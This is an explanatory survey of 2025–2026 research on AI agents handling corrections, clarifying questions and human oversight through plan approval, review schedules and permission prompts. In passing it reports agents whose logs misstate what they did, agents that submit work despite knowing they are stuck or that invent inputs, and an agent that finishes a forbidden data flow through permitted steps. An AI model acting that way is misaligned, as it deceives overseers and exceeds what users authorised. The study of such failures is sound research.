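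The worker might send the same message whether the agent misunderstood them or they changed their mind, but a question at the second step would have prevented only the misunderstanding. If the worker hadn't yet changed their mind, they would have answered "calendar quarters", and the agent would have built the same table with more confidence.

After a misunderstanding, the agent should reread the worker's earlier messages in light of the correction, because they are still evidence about the same goal. After a change of mind, some of those messages describe a goal the worker no longer has. The same problem arises with robots, which is why Aronson and Short proposed letting the influence of old joystick input fade. A worker who has changed their mind may still want both tables, so the agent may also need to know what to keep.

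Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish three kinds of message in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. A clarification supplies missing information about an existing aim, a new request adds to or changes what the user wants, and a corrective message reports that the agent hasn't done something the user already asked for.

### Newer models

Both timing experiments used models from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. More recent tests include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but none repeats the experiment by Gulati and colleagues.

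Feng and colleagues gave 12 models 61 software projects. The models completed 40.3% of projects when they received all the requirements at the start, and 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages. GPT-6 Astra went from 59.0% to 68.9%. Late information does no harm here, probably because each stage extends earlier work without contradicting it, and because the agent can devote a fresh turn to each one.

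Repairs were much harder. When a stage failed its tests and the user reported the problem, agents got everything working within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. When they fixed one requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. These failures were mainly execution errors, because the user had already stated the requirements.

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes real changes of mind. In its 181 web tasks, a user might ask for a daytime flight, look at the results and then ask for an overnight one. Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in 36.5% of tasks, and the best of the five models did so in 43.1%. Replacing a requirement was not consistently harder than adding one. On the easier set of tasks, all five models met a smaller share of the requirements when the user replaced one than when the user added one. On the harder set, all five met a larger share after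 replacements. The replacement tasks were not the same as the addition tasks, which may explain both results.

The *DynaRev* experiments also show a weakness in timing messages by the percentage of the run completed. The researchers sent each change when the agent reached a particular stage, such as seeing the first search results. For half of the tasks, the earliest and latest agents reached that stage more than 36 percentage points apart. A message sent at 50% can therefore reach one agent before it has chosen anything and another when it is almost finished.

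The most recent figures on timing come from *SWE-Shift* (2026), in which Huang, Li and colleagues saved a coding agent's state partway through a task and continued from it twice, once with a change and once without. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Its combined score, which mainly counts cases where both continuations succeeded, was 20 percentage points lower for late changes than for early ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 15 points lower for late changes, while a few weaker systems scored up to three points higher.

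Most of these changes did not come from the user. For example, a colleague might edit the code, or a tool might stop accepting old commands. The scoring is also strict, so an agent can fail for not rechecking its evidence even if its code passes the tests. But the changes closest to a late clarification were newly disclosed facts or constraints, and on those, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero and the best scored 16%.

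Wasted work may not explain all of the loss. Huang and colleagues placed each change before the first step that depended on it in a reference solution, so an agent on a similar path would have had little to undo. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a large loss even when there was hardly any work to undo. In most of the tests, the user revised a request over a long conversation and the model only had to give a final answer. The average score was 0.78 when the model got the final request directly, 0.73 when that request came first and was followed by an equally long conversation with no changes, and 0.47 when the user made changes along the way. The old requirements stayed in the conversation and seem to have influenced the answer.

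How the agent receives the correction therefore matters as well as when. In *SWE-Shift*, telling agents about the change, letting them look up the current state and deleting the earlier conversation raised the combined scores of five systems by 6 to 9 points. For four of the five, deleting the conversation helped most. In *DynaRev*, one model met 65% of requirements when it carried on after each change, and 72% when it received a single rewritten request and kept its place in the browser. Deleting the conversation didn't change that model's score, so doing so doesn't always help. Rewriting the request and also restarting the browser lowered the score to 53%, because the agent had to repeat work and sometimes ran out of steps.

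A prompt correction can also stop an error from spreading. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from the last. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. When agents received a message after each failure saying only that a check had failed, and had one chance to repair it, the share of series that ended with everything working rose from 51% to 59%. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half when it named the failing test. Repaired mistakes no longer harmed later requests.

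## Can agents tell when to ask a clarifying question?

If the agent had asked a question at the second step, the office worker would have avoided both the wrong report and the late repair. But an agent that asks about every detail makes more work for the user than it saves, so it needs to judge which questions are worth an interruption.

Suppose a longer version of the report takes 60 actions, and there is a 0.3 probability that the agent has misread the request. If it has, it must redo all 60 actions, so guessing costs 18 actions on average. A question that costs the equivalent of 5 actions and settles the matter is clearly worth asking. In general, asking pays when

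*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the guess is wrong, *L* is the number of actions a wrong guess would waste, and *c* is the cost of the question. The break-even probability is *c*/*L*, which here is 5/60, or about 8%.

| Actions a wrong guess would waste | Probability of error above which a 5-action question pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never pays |
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 17% |
| 60 | 8% |
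| 600 | 0.8% |

An assistant that plans like the fork system, as if the true goal will appear at the next step, assumes that a wrong guess would lose only one action. Its expected loss from guessing is 0.3 actions, and even a guess that was certain to be wrong would lose less than asking, so it never asks. That is reasonable when a user is steering with a joystick, but in an unattended run the same assistant would lose 18 actions per task on average instead of 5, or 1,300 extra actions over 100 tasks.

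The answer depends on treating an interruption as equivalent to 5 agent actions, and that number is invented. It could be higher, since a person's attention is more valuable than an agent's actions. If an interruption were equivalent to 20 actions, the break-even probability would be 33% and the agent should guess.

### Searching, asking and waiting

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* divides the burden of a question into the interruption, the effort of answering and the delay to the task. The delay can be zero if the agent has something else to do. Suppose the worker takes as long to reply as the agent takes to perform 10 actions, and the agent has 10 actions of work that doesn't depend on the meaning of "quarterly". If the agent asks before doing that work, the answer arrives just as the work ends, whereas if it asks afterwards, it has to sit idle until the worker replies. An agent with other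 work can therefore be better off asking before it gets stuck.

The alternative to asking is to look for the answer in old files. In the paper's model, a requirement is in the records with probability *r*, and each search finds it with probability *α* if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*rα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

With *r* at 0.6 and *α* at 0.5, this is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second, 14% for the third and 8% for the fourth. The agent should search while the odds are good and then ask. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer next depends on all the waiting questions, and the paper proves that no policy based on each task alone is optimal. Its own policy, which calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules in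 864 simulated cases. These results assume that the agent knows it lacks something and has good estimates of the probabilities.

### Putting a number on a question

Can a language model supply those probabilities? Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had models estimate everything the decision rule needs. The value of a question *q* is

*VoI*(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) × *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*).

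Here *b* is the current goal estimate, and *V*(*b*) is the expected result of the best action under that estimate. The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and *b*ᵧ is the estimate after the user answers *y*. In the 60-action example, *V*(*b*) is −18 and *V*(*b*ᵧ) is zero whatever the answer, so the question is worth 18 actions, or 13 after subtracting the 5-action penalty for asking. The model outputs a probability for each possible goal, predicts how the user would answer, and then outputs new probabilities for each predicted answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value after the penalty, and acts when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

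Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a version of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. In the other tests, it had either to predict which of three flights a user would choose or to shop for an item after the researchers had removed details from the request. The main comparison methods asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

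An agent that stops asking questions at a fixed confidence threshold doesn't consider how serious a mistake would be. It would use the same 90% threshold to identify an animal as to diagnose a disease. In one pair of examples, the value-of-information agent, which does consider the stakes, kept asking about a disease for several rounds after the threshold agent had stopped. It matched or beat the best alternative method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition.

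The method did worst when the penalty per question was high. With Gemini playing Twenty Questions at a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best rival. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than the zero an agent would have scored by asking nothing. It must have asked questions whose answers weren't worth the penalty, perhaps because the model overestimated how much they would help. The models' stated probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals.

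A bigger limitation for office work is that Dong and colleagues gave the agent its lists of possible actions and questions, which nobody writes for a quarterly report. If the model gives fiscal quarters a probability of zero, the calculated value of asking about them is also zero. The robot with no drawer on its list had the same problem.

### Deleting information and seeing who asks

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents ask for information that has been removed from complete instructions. A language model splits each instruction into pieces, such as a filename, a threshold or a data source. It rates how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, then deletes one or two pieces concerning goals, constraints, inputs or context. Gulati and colleagues later took their timing tasks from this benchmark.

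Agents then attempt each new version several times. Pu and colleagues call a version outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but they end in different states, and benign if every attempt succeeds. They discard versions where the deletion created another valid task. For example, an agent asked to find "all users" has no reason to suspect that the original request was for users aged 18 to 34. Of the 285 versions in the final set, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro supplied 100 each, and TheAgentCompany supplied 85.

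The table gives pass@3 on MCP-Atlas, where the agents use online tools.

| | Complete instruction | Information removed | Removed, but the agent can ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

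The scores of 100% occur because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these three models had already solved. Asking recovered 31 of the 53 points that Opus 4.5 lost. Most of the recovery was on outcome-critical tasks, where its score rose from 14% to 70%. There was little to gain on benign tasks, and GPT-5.2's score dropped from 95% to 85% when it could ask, a difference of two tasks.

GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run on MCP-Atlas, compared with 0.8 for Opus 4.5, but the two models gained almost the same amount, so its extra questions seem to have helped very little. Frequent asking seemed much more useful on the code-repair tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, as in the sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran, and its score hardly changed.

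The 22-point gain for GPT-5.2 is probably overstated. Without the missing information, the model solved none of the outcome-critical code tasks and all of the others. Such a sharp split suggests that Pu and colleagues used GPT-5.2's own runs to sort the tasks. The other three models solved between 26% and 45% of the same "critical" tasks without asking. If tasks were classed as critical because GPT-5.2 had failed them, it would have solved some on a second try even without a user.

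On TheAgentCompany's harder office tasks, asking helped every model by only 4 to 7 points, although GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs.

### A waiting user and a busy one

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent would respond to how much a question would burden the user. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with different descriptions of the user in its prompt. When it couldn't ask questions, it met an average of 39.3% of sub-goals.

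| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked most often on outcome-critical tasks with a waiting user, about one question per run, and least often on benign tasks with a busy user, 0.22 per run. Compared with giving no description of the user, describing the user as waiting led the agent to ask 80 more questions, which added 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per question. Describing the user as busy led it to hold back 62 questions that would have added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. Telling an agent that its user is busy therefore suppresses useful questions as well as trivial ones.

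Whether that is a mistake, and whether GPT-5.2 asks too many questions, depends on how much an interruption disrupts the user's work, which the study doesn't measure. A developer who would lose an afternoon to a wrong guess might happily answer two questions, but an executive running ten agents might not.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent may not discover that an instruction is incomplete until it opens the database. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this problem with 300 tasks, half in code repair and half in writing database queries. Human annotators added 1,131 "blockers" to the tasks, an average of 3.8 each. Some blockers are missing values, such as the time limit that defines a "quick pit stop" in a request to count them. Others are phrases with several valid readings, or requirements that contradict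 each other. The agent has a tool for asking a simulated human questions. The simulated human supplies the missing information if the question concerns a blocker and otherwise replies only "irrelevant question".

Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers by asking when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task and the ability to ask. Asking all the questions at the start would therefore have missed most of the blockers, even though that is usually the least disruptive time to ask about a goal.

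To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues combine precision, the share of questions that concern a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers resolved:

*Ask-F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*).

An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

| | pass@3 with full information | pass@3 when the agent must ask | Recall | Precision |
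|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Code: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Code: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Code: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The success rates understate how well the agents ask questions, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each blocker would resolve all four in a task only 14% of the time, though three attempts improve its chances. Recall better measures how often agents notice a gap and ask about it, and no model reached 50% recall in code repair. Precision may also slightly understate the agents' ability, since a sensible question about anything other than a registered blocker counts as irrelevant.

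Trinh and colleagues used a language model as a judge to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly continued with a false belief and gave no sign of noticing a gap, while Claude noticed more often. In 45% of the failures the judge classified as "alignment", Claude's reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted its work anyway. Better detection of uncertainty would help the GPT models, but Claude also needs to act on the uncertainty it detects.

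The researchers regard these patterns as stable traits of each model family because they appear in both kinds of task. But the *LHAW* results make it risky to generalise across versions, because GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model there, while GPT-5.4 asked too little here. The models, tasks and prompts all differ, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

### Assumptions the agent doesn't notice

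An agent can't ask about an assumption it hasn't noticed, and missing information may be harder to notice when a vague word takes its place. Pu and colleagues compared deleting part of an instruction with replacing it with a phrase such as "the file". On candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time after a deletion and 19.2% after a vague replacement. They suggest that vague phrases lead agents to guess confidently, while an obvious omission may prompt them to look for what is missing. "Quarterly" is vague in this way because the request reads naturally without the word "fiscal".

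Guessing also seems to be common where mistakes could do real damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on 2,208 versions of tasks in running software systems, and checked what each agent had changed. It concluded that missing detail mainly makes agents guess rather than fail. Its scoring separates safe successes from runs that changed the wrong target or more than the user had authorised. An ordinary success rate would count those runs as failures, the same as runs in which the agent stopped without acting, which do far less harm.

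*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites similar findings from two earlier benchmarks. In one, ten language models all asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations got longer. In the other, agents tended to invent missing tool inputs instead of asking for them. Both findings are relevant to long unattended runs, where the context keeps growing and most actions need some input.

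### Training agents to ask better questions

Models can be trained, at least partly, to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 120 tasks to train Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Each question that addressed a blocker earned a reward of 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question a penalty of 0.1. The model also received a reward at the end for the share of blockers found. Under the per-question rewards alone, asking has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of addressing a blocker is above 25%. Training improved recall, precision and success on new tasks. A model trained only on databases also asked better questions about code, and one trained only on code asked better questions about databases, so the models had learned something more general than a list of gaps typical of one domain.

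Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a bug report with missing details and asks all its questions before another model, Seed OSS 36B, begins the repair. GPT-5 simulates the user and answers from the complete report.

The four equal parts of the training reward favour questions whose answers aren't already in the bug report, questions specific to the bug, questions the user can answer, and questions about information that matters for the repair. To set the weights for the last part, the researchers removed different details from 700 reports and modelled which details best predicted success. Error messages were the strongest predictor, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They are also easy for a user to paste, whereas the user probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run.

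| Questioner | Bugs fixed, out of 250 | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed: complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI about matched GPT-5's success rate while asking 41% fewer questions. Their results differed by only three bugs, which is not evidence that CLARITI is better. Its questions recovered three quarters of the success lost when details were missing.

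The reason the training worked is less clear. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions had a success rate of 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm. But a judge rated 34% of that version's questions answerable, compared with 37% for the full version. For an early version, before reinforcement learning, 38% of questions were rated answerable, but it fixed only 24.2% of the bugs. Such a small difference in answerability can't easily explain a 12-point difference in success.

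Even for GPT-5 and CLARITI, only about 37% of the questions they asked could be answered from the complete report, or roughly 1.9 useful questions per bug for GPT-5 and 1.1 for CLARITI. CLARITI also asks no questions after the repair begins, so it would miss the kind of gap that Opus 4.6 found only by exploring.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a more direct reward. A fixed model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward for the question is the logarithm of the ratio. A reply that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a reward of about 0.59, and one that changes nothing gives zero. This reward resembles the value of information, but it doesn't account for how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be.

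### Newer models and real people

Most of the models in these experiments date from late 2025 or early 2026, but the most recent results suggest that newer models still have difficulty choosing which questions to ask.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested four newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. A simulated operator knew facts that weren't in the records, such as that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. The share of first plans that were impossible to carry out was 5% to 28% when the models had all these facts at the start, and 58% to 98% when they had to ask for them. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of the four and asked the most questions, about eight per task.

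A solver can compute whether each fact in the tasks changes the best plan, so it is possible to tell exactly which questions are worth asking. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so an agent gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose is worth asking about because it does change the recipe.

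Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with similar ones that made no difference to the plan. Across the four models, leaving out one that asked almost nothing, agents learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of their useless counterparts. This slight preference disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the useful facts.

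The benchmark is harder than a real conversation because its rules let the operator answer only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "is anything unusual today?" learns nothing, although a real dispatcher would probably answer, and it might be the best question available. The test is therefore a better measure of whether an agent can work out which details matter than of whether it could get them from a cooperative person.

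Tang and colleagues also checked how closely simulated users resemble people, which matters for every benchmark described here. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left it out in 7% of replies. The final plans were still about equally good. Of those made with human operators, 7.6% were impossible to carry out, compared with 6.1% of those made with the simulated one. The participants had the relevant facts in front of them and a program that checked each plan, so real users might well be less helpful.

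Asking is less useful when some answers are unhelpful, but it can still be worthwhile. If only half the replies settle the matter, the question in the 60-action example is worth 9 actions instead of 18, and the break-even probability rises from 8% to 17%. A slow reply does more harm when the agent has nothing else to do. A confidently wrong reply is worse than an unhelpful or slow one, because the agent will probably stop looking for the right answer.

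### Can questions become rare?

A user might accept many questions from an agent in the first week if it asked few by the tenth. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied when an agent can reduce its questions like this if some mistakes can't be undone. At each of *T* steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the overall chance of avoiding it. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes how risky an action was, so it learns only by asking.

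The negative result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, the worst-case regret approaches one. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This holds even if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

A numerical version of the construction shows why. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It will choose wrongly about 450,000 times, and these small risks add up, leaving it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding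 catastrophe.

The positive result also requires that the mentor follow a rule from a known family simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues require the family to have a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, both standard measures of complexity. With the VC dimension, the situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't concentrate them on a few awkward points. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and checks with the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor has already shown the action the algorithm is about to take. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero.

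The share of steps on which an agent asks a question may approach zero very slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would allow about 100,000 questions when *n* is one, but about 720,000 when *n* is ten. These are upper limits, and a practical system might need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues also leave open whether similar guarantees are possible when an agent has a single attempt, its irreversible actions determine what happens next, and it must do useful work as well as stay safe.

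The positive result is encouraging for an agent that prepares reports for the same worker every quarter. The agent could ask about fiscal quarters once, reuse the answer, and ask again when a request looked unfamiliar. But if a colleague who uses calendar quarters sends the same request in the same words, it will look familiar and the agent won't ask, unless its description of the situation includes who is asking.

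## Do check-ins, approvals and checkpoints bring correction back?

A person who looks at an agent's work may notice an assumption that the agent missed. The office worker could approve the agent's plan before it starts, approve individual actions during the run, or review the work at intervals, and each of these can give the agent new evidence about what the worker wants. Returning the work to a checkpoint gives the agent no new evidence and only limits how much it has to redo once somebody has noticed the error.

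| Device | What the person looks at | How the quarterly report could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The plan says only "group sales by quarter" |
| Approving an action | The next command | Each database query looks routine |
| Reviewing at intervals | The work so far | The worker skims the chart and misses the month labels |
| Restoring a checkpoint | Nothing new | The agent rereads the same request and makes the same choice |

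Some products combine several of these methods. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a web agent whose users can edit its plan, take over the browser at any point, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also combined methods. They set limits before delegating, drafted plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

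### Approving a plan

A goal error takes the least work to correct in the plan, because the agent hasn't built anything on it yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch flawed plans. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. About half could edit the agent's plan, and about half could step in while the agent carried it out. The plans for three of the six tasks had flaws.

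The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. On the flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of people in each group had calibrated trust. On the sound plans, 75% to 97% did. The average over all six tasks was about 50%, the same as if people had trusted every plan.

Editing often made plans worse, lowering the average quality of the sound ones from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It did help with one flawed plan, which had combined two actions in a single step, causing the agent to skip a transaction. Editing raised the share of correct outcomes on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. Stepping in during execution clearly helped on one task, where the agent tended to pick a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. The share of correct outcomes there rose from about 5% to 23%.

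These participants checked plans against goals the researchers gave them, and people may read more carefully when the goal is their own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently aren't approving every plan automatically. But users may reject a plan only to request a small change, and the figure doesn't show how many of the accepted plans were wrong.

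Whether the office worker spots a misunderstanding depends largely on the plan's wording. The worker will probably object at once to "total sales for January to March", but could agree to "total sales by quarter" while meaning something different from the agent.

### How often to review

Reviewing the work itself can expose a misreading that the plan concealed, but each review takes up the person's time. Suppose that an agent makes errors at a rate of *r* per action. Each review costs the equivalent of *c* actions and finds any error, and the agent then redoes everything from the error onwards. If the person reviews the work every *t* actions, the reviews cost *c*/*t* per action. About *rt* errors arise between one review and the next. On average an error arises halfway through the interval, so it wastes *t*/2 actions. Spread over the whole interval, that is *rt*/2 per action, and the total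 cost per action is about

*c*/*t* + *rt*/2.

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, at

*t* = √(2*c*/*r*).

With an error every 200 actions (*r* = 0.005) and a review that costs 4 actions, the best interval is 40 actions.

| Actions between reviews | Cost of reviewing, per action | Cost of redoing work, per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
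| 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is useful. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the loss by only a quarter, so a rough guess at the error rate is enough. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors can go only twice as long between reviews.

The assumption that a review finds every error is much too generous. If each review catches an error only half the time, an error survives one extra interval on average and wastes 1.5*t* actions instead of 0.5*t*. The best interval then falls to about 23 actions, and the overhead rises to 0.35 per action. An inattentive reviewer should therefore review more often, although frequent reviews may have caused the inattention.

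Evenly spaced reviews make sense for errors that can arise at any time, but a misunderstanding of the request is there from the start, so an early review saves more work. In the 60-action version of the report, with its 30% chance of a misreading, the expected loss is 18 actions if the worker looks only at the end. Counting the review itself as 4 actions, a single review after action 40 reduces the expected loss to 16 (4 plus 30% of 40), and one after action 4 reduces it to 5.2 (4 plus 30% of 4). The review can't come much earlier, because the agent doesn't group the sales into quarters until the third action, and until then the worker would have nothing to object to. Once the worker has confirmed the reading, later reviews only have to catch new errors, so even spacing is reasonable again.

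The interval between reviews is closely related to neglect tolerance, the robotics measure of how long a person can leave a robot alone. Suppose the worker wants at least an 80% chance that the work is still right. If the agent makes an error every 200 actions on average, the chance falls below 80% after about 45 actions, so its neglect tolerance is about 45 actions. But if there is a 30% chance that the agent misread the request, the work has only a 70% chance of being right before the agent has done anything, and its neglect tolerance is zero until somebody confirms that it understood the request.

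Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more detailed schedule and tested it with people. Their model measures the user's time in seconds. In the model, a user who finds a wrong result returns to the last verified step, checks each step until they find the first wrong one, tells the agent what to fix, and waits while it redoes the rest. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the review points that minimize the expected time.

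Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Scheduled reviews cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single review at the end to 229 seconds. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the scheduled reviews.

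The saving would probably be smaller with a good agent. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, whereas the agents in the model would get about a third of tasks entirely right. The mistakes were also execution errors where the right action was obvious, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. The results support early review, but they don't show how well people recognise when an agent has misunderstood their request.

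### What reviewers miss

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking a web agent's work, each with 12 participants. In the first, people used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once and could edit its plans, take over or try again. Still, 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer, as did 5 of 10 attempts to collect a website's tuna appetisers in a file.

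In one attempt to order a pizza, the agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use real agents and found that the most common fault was this same kind of mismatch between what an agent reported doing and what it did. One log recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account can't catch this kind of error.

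For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This is roughly what the office worker needs, since the list would include "quarters are calendar quarters". People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the answer was right. Twelve people are too few to measure such effects precisely. Still, participants often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. This is worrying because everything the agent does with the calendar-quarter table is reasonable.

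The researchers set the questions in the final study, so participants had to check facts they didn't already know. But the office worker knows when the company's fiscal year starts, which should make the error easier to spot if the months are visible on the page and the worker is reading, not just scrolling.

### Approving single actions

A permission prompt stops the agent before a particular command so the user can decide whether to allow it. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figure. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts.

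Anthropic therefore showed 1,053 paid testers one prompt to approve a plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so owners of real code might do better. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low early in the session. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing the prompts.

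Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, which matters if a system uses those approvals to learn what the user wants. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

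Better permission prompts help up to a point. In one scenario from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. In the study, 80 people each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four prompts.

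| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact command, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
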